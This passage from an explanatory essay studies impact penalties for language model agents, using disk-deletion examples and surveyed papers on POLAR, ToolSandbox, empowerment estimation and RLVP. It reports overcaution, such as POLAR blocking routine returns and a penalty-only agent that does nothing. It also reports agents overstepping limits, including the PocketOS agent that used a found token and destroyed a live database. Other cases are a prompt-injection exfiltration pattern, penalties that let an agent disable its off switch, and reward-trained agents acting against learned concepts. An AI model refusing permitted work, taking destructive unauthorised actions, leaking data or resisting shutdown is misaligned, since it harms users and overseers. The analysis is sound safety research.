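Reversible steps can also add up to a large change. If an agent cancels 20 bookings at a loss of $20 each, the customers lose $400, but POLAR's score for the whole sequence is still 0.855 because no single step is worse than that. The program also calculates a cumulative loss, which would rise with every cancellation, but it uses this number only to choose between recovery plans, never to refuse a call.

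Waghmare and Sufi address one harmful combination of calls, in which an agent reads confidential data and then opens a web page whose address contains that data. Each call looks like reading on its own, but together they leak the data. Once the agent has read something, their program therefore raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule would have paused the agent for approval at the harmful step in all 29 recordings of successful attacks, while a rule of asking before every change would have done so in 18. Gradual damage within one system, like the 20 cancellations, needs a different rule.

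Finally, people often want changes that can't be undone. In the retail tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are routine customer service requests. With an impact penalty, a large enough benefit to the customer could outweigh the loss, as with the omelette, but POLAR's fixed threshold doesn't allow this.

The agent could instead ask for approval. POLAR has a mode that requests confirmation rather than refusing, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records were inconsistent. Waghmare and Sufi found that their program would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, slightly more than the 1,895 requests needed to ask before every change.

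## Estimating what can still be done after an action

A reversibility label on a delete command is the same whether the command removes temporary files or the only copy of a project. AUP could penalize the two deletions differently, because its penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's chances of achieving other goals. To use AUP on a language model agent, a developer needs a way to estimate those chances.

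### Three goals and a full disk

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent can do nothing, delete a cache (temporary files that programs can rebuild), or delete a project folder, which frees the most space. The developer has chosen three auxiliary goals: running the project's tests, opening a report, and restoring yesterday's version of the project.

| | Do nothing | Delete the cache | Delete the folder |
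|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of running the tests | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Chance of opening the report | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of restoring yesterday's version | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Penalty before weighting | 0 | 0.02 | 1.70 |

If achieving an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the goal's Q-value is the chance of achieving it. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each chance after the action and after doing nothing. For the folder, the penalty is 0.90 + 0 + 0.80 = 1.70.

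Without a penalty, the agent deletes the folder. With one, deleting the folder scores 0.9 − 1.70λ and deleting the cache scores 0.6 − 0.02λ, so the agent deletes the cache instead once λ exceeds 0.3/1.68, or about 0.18. If λ is above 30, it deletes neither. A designer could easily choose a λ between these two values.

The example favors AUP, though, because two of the three goals concern the project. If the folder had held family photos and none of the goals involved them, deleting it would have incurred no penalty.

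It also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Suppose instead that the disk will fill up before the agent's next turn and stop a database service that all three goals depend on. Deleting either the cache or the folder would prevent this.

| | Do nothing | Delete the cache | Delete the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of running the tests | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Chance of opening the report | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
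| Chance of restoring yesterday's version | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Penalty before weighting | 0 | 2.42 | 0.84 |

Deleting the cache now has a larger penalty than deleting the folder, because it keeps all three goals achievable and in the baseline they mostly aren't. Deleting the folder ruins two of the goals, which brings the result closer to the baseline. The agent deletes the folder when λ is below about 1.07 and lets the service stop when λ is above that. Deleting the cache is the sensible choice, but the agent doesn't do it at any value of λ.

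Penalizing only losses would help somewhat. The penalty would then be zero for the cache and 0.05 for the folder, so the agent would choose the cache if λ were above 6. But a designer who had set λ to, say, 1 after testing the penalty on ordinary disks would still lose the folder. Penalizing only losses also lets an agent disable its off switch. Measuring from the moment before the disk filled would restore the penalties of 0.02 and 1.70, and doing nothing would carry a penalty of 2.44. This is the starting-state baseline, which penalizes the agent for changes that other people make.

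### Trying every action from a saved state

The most direct way to find out what an agent can still do after an action is to let it act and then test it. On a live system, the test would come too late to prevent the action, but a program can save a simulated environment and restore it repeatedly.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that call tools. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and sorted the agent's options into four kinds:

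- asking the user a question;
- searching for information;
- making a change that someone can undo;
- making a change that nobody can undo.

For each available option at each saved state, they started the agent from a copy of that state, made it take the option for a single turn, and then let it finish the task as usual. This gave 3,115 outcomes, about three per decision point. For each outcome they recorded whether the task succeeded, how costly the interaction was, and whether the agent had made a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

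This provides most of what AUP needs, but it measures success at the original task rather than at other goals. In the disk example, it would show that deleting the folder frees the most space. The agent would be penalised only if the deletion was unauthorised, and the penalty would be the same whatever the folder contained. None of the four options is a plain no-op either, although searching comes close because it leaves the environment unchanged.

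A developer could adapt the method by giving the agent an auxiliary goal after each option instead of letting it finish the task. With three goals and ten attempts at each, the 3,115 branches would need 93,450 runs. That may be feasible once, to produce training data, but an agent couldn't run such tests before every command on a user's computer.

Ten attempts would also give rough estimates. Suppose the agent achieves a goal 90 percent of the time whether or not it deletes the cache. The success rates from two sets of ten attempts will still differ by 0.10 on average, by chance. Since AUP adds up absolute differences, these errors don't cancel. In the disk example they would raise the cache's penalty from 0.02 to about 0.2. That is still far below 1.70, so ten attempts are enough to detect a disaster. To tell a 95 percent chance from a 93 percent chance with any confidence, the developer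 would need more than a thousand attempts per option. The no-op's penalty is always exactly zero because AUP compares it with itself, so noisy estimates push the agent towards doing nothing.

Liu and colleagues ran each option only once, with the model on its most predictable setting. When they labelled the same states three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Many of those options may have been about equally good, in which case their ranking matters little. But a penalty that applies to small differences would also apply to this noise.

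A saved state also has to include whatever would happen while the agent waits. If the disk is filling because customers keep sending orders, but the copy receives no orders, the copy's disk will stop filling while the agent does nothing. The runs would then reproduce the first table even though the second is correct. ToolSandbox can simulate everything that matters to its tasks because researchers wrote the tasks, but a company's server depends on other systems that nobody can copy along with it.

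### Predicting the result without trying it

If running every action is too slow, a network can learn to predict the results. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the outcomes of actions that had been run. The model reads the last twelve turns and a proposed option, and predicts success, cost and critical errors. The agent then carries out the option with the best predicted total.

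On 89 task families kept out of development, this raised the average ToolSandbox score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the size of the agent. For two of the three sizes, the uncertainty across task families was large enough that the true effect could be zero. Critical errors rose in every evaluation of the final system for which Liu and colleagues reported them, and they say explicitly that this is not a safety result.

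One of their failures matters for AUP too. When the predictor chose the agent's options throughout a task, the score fell by 0.07. It improved only after they added a rule that returned control to the agent once the predictor had made the same choice three times in a row. The predictions describe what happens if the agent departs from its habits for one turn and then returns to them. If it keeps departing from them, the data used to make the predictions no longer reflect how it behaves. AUP would have the same problem during training, because a change in the agent's behaviour also changes what it can achieve afterwards. Freezing the auxiliary Q-values, as in SafeLife, keeps the training target fixed but may leave the estimates out of date.

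A language model could also write out the missing MDP, with its states, actions and probabilities, so that the penalty can be computed exactly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests the writing step and names relative reachability and AUP among the methods that presuppose such a model. The researchers described nine simple games to five language models and asked each one three times for a formal model of each game. Of the 135 results, 134 ran without internal errors, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own version.

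Newer systems were not clearly better at this. Llama 3.3 70B matched the reference in 9 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 27. The researchers had switched off the systems' step-by-step reasoning, and their comparison can count a harmless choice, such as splitting one state into two, as a difference. The generated models that didn't match may therefore still have been useful. But even in these games with known rules, the most common fault was structure that the reference didn't contain. In the disk example, if the generated model leaves out only the database service, the program will correctly calculate the penalties for a situation that the agent isn't in.

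### Influence measured in bits

A developer could avoid choosing goals by measuring how much control an agent has. Empowerment, a concept from information theory, is the amount of information that an agent's action carries about a later state. If an agent picks between two doors at random and each leads to a different room, knowing its choice tells an observer which room it will be in, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same room, its empowerment is 0.

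Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated this quantity from records of what agents read and did. Their method, EELMA, turns each text into a list of numbers and trains one network to recognise which later text followed from a given situation, and another to do the same when also given the action. The estimate is how much the action improves recognition. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations with those values of between 0.80 and 0.94.

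They also applied EELMA to simulated websites. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error. Nobody had labelled logging in as important, so the result is promising for detecting when an agent gains access to something, as the agent at PocketOS did with the token it found.

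As an impact penalty, though, empowerment has the wrong baseline. The score of a single action depends on

log₂(P(later state | situation, action) / P(later state | situation))

The lower probability is an average over everything the agent tends to do in that situation. Suppose an agent deletes the project folder in 1 percent of cases, and nobody can restore it. Deleting the folder raises the probability that it is gone from 1 percent to 100 percent, so the deletion scores log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Creating a harmless file with an odd name scores the same if the agent does that equally rarely. If the agent instead deletes the folder in 99 percent of cases, the deletion scores about 0.01 bits and leaving the folder alone scores 6.6. The KL penalty had much the same fault.

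The estimates can also rise for reasons unrelated to control over the task. On the simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B visited websites outside the simulation in about 40 percent of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment. In a set of retail tasks that all the models mostly failed, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they made up many tool calls and received a variety of error messages.

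Song and colleagues also tried the easier method of prompting a language model to estimate empowerment directly. They gave it the definition and statistics on where each action led, but its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. The prompt specified a scale from 0 to 10, while the true averages were below 0.3 bits, so some of the gap may come from a difference in units. A developer who plans to fill in the disk table by prompting a model for the probabilities should at least check a few of them by running the actions.

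All of these figures concern the agent's own influence, which is only a stand-in for what people can achieve. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) instead trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment. As far as they knew, nobody had trained a language model agent on that principle before.

When the next stretch of a program is easy to predict, the programmer has no real decision to make, so their method trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. Suppose a language model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of the whole stretch is 0.95 after one token, then falls to 0.86, 0.77 and 0.38 with each token added. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this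 assistant to a comparison assistant 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often.

This is an example of training a language model to preserve someone's options, but it doesn't involve a penalty, a baseline or any estimate of what the programmer could do after a given action. Predictability is a reasonable guide to where a programmer has decisions to make, but it would be a poor guide to which deletions are safe, since a command to empty a folder can be predictable and still destroy the only copy of a file.

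### Training an agent on the penalty

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a language model agent with AUP or relative reachability, though someone may have done it under another name or inside a company. The closest published work leaves out the part that made those penalties general.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning with a penalty for listed bad actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, such as a ban on destructive shell commands, and subtracts a fixed amount for every violation. The agent still earns its usual reward for completing the task.

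The reason was partly technical. A common way to train language models compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the average. If four attempts all fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing. If one of the four also ran a destructive command and lost 1 point for it, that attempt scores 0.75 below the average and the others score 0.25 above. The model then learns to avoid the command even though it can't yet do the task.

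They tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks where an agent types real shell commands. With the penalty, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent completed about 10 percent of the tasks with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference within the noise. It had not simply stopped acting, since it issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of 4. But the success rate was too low to tell whether the penalty would hinder a capable agent. On easier administration and customer service tasks, success stayed high while violations fell to nearly zero.

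When Li and Shi used the penalty without any reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Designers of impact penalties knew this problem well. To get both good behaviour and high success reliably, Li and Shi also needed a reward for doing what was required, a few scripted demonstrations, and a penalty that faded out once the agent complied.

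Kovalenko and Redchych found a related result with small office agents, although they trained on fixed examples instead of by trial and error. Training the models to suppress examples of bad calls added nothing beyond further training on good ones, while examples of a particular good behaviour taught exactly that behaviour. A penalty may likewise teach an agent little unless it is combined with examples of good behaviour.

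The penalty in *RLVP* has no baseline and no deviation measure. In the disk example, a rule against recursive deletion would penalize deleting either the cache or the project folder, unless somebody wrote an exception. Other recipes don't include rules like this and leave harmful actions to general judgement. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which describes training for safe tool use, the reward combines a judge's preference between whole attempts with points for correct formatting and a deduction for turns longer than 400 tokens. An agent that damages something loses reward for it only if the judge notices the damage and counts it against the attempt.

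Turner's suggestion of combining AUP with value heads would supply what these methods lack. He didn't work out the details, but one version could follow the stages of the SafeLife experiment:

1. The developer collects outcomes for many auxiliary goals from saved states, as described above.
2. A value head for each goal learns to predict, from the conversation and a proposed tool call, the chance of still achieving that goal. The developer then freezes these heads.
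3. During training on ordinary tasks, the program compares each head's prediction for the proposed call with its prediction for waiting, and subtracts λ times the total difference from the reward.

The heads would add little computation, since they reuse the language model's computation. Song and colleagues had a language model generate extra goals for their simulated websites, and a developer could produce hundreds of auxiliary goals the same way instead of using random numbers. These goals would come close to the broad sample of human concerns that Krakovna preferred. With hundreds of goals, the developer would have to decide whether to add up the changes or average them. If deleting the folder affects only 2 goals out of 100, the changes add up to 1.70 but average 0.017, so λ would have to be 100 times as large with averaging to give the same penalty.

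Value heads could also help guard against the kind of guess that destroyed the PocketOS database. If one in ten volumes with an unclear name held live data during training, a well-trained head would predict that deleting such a volume noticeably lowers the chance of achieving the goals that depend on that data. The agent would be penalized for this risk even when it believed that the volume was only a test copy. A head could learn this only if the developer put unclearly named volumes with live data into the simulation.

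The agent could also use the same numbers to decide when to check with the user, as Turner wanted. An agent that asks whenever the unweighted penalty exceeds 0.5 would delete the cache without asking but would ask before deleting the folder. In the version where the disk is about to fill, it would ask about both, and the service would stop while the agent waited for an answer.

A developer can also apply this kind of penalty without training the agent on it. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an AUP-style penalty that used language model scores instead of Q-values kept violation rates near a chosen target.

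Whether anyone will need to train with AUP depends partly on how future agents learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by "learning predominantly from experience", whereas today's language models learn mostly from human text, examples and preferences. Both are leading reinforcement learning researchers, and Sutton has a stake in the forecast because he has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

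If they are right, training will look much more like what the designers of impact penalties had in mind, in which an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts. Developers already do this to some extent when they train reasoning models on rewards for correct answers. Turner's optimism about robots and vases would also be less justified, because it depends on the concepts that language models learn from human text. An agent that learns mostly from rewards may keep those concepts and still learn to act against them when that earns more reward.

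Learning from real experience would make the penalty harder to compute. Li and Shi have in mind agents that phone a bank on someone's behalf, and nobody can repeat a call under the same conditions to see what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent. An agent that learns on the job also lacks the harmless practice that the AUP agent had in SafeLife, so its developer would have to train the value heads in a simulation beforehand and trust them on calls that the simulation didn't include.
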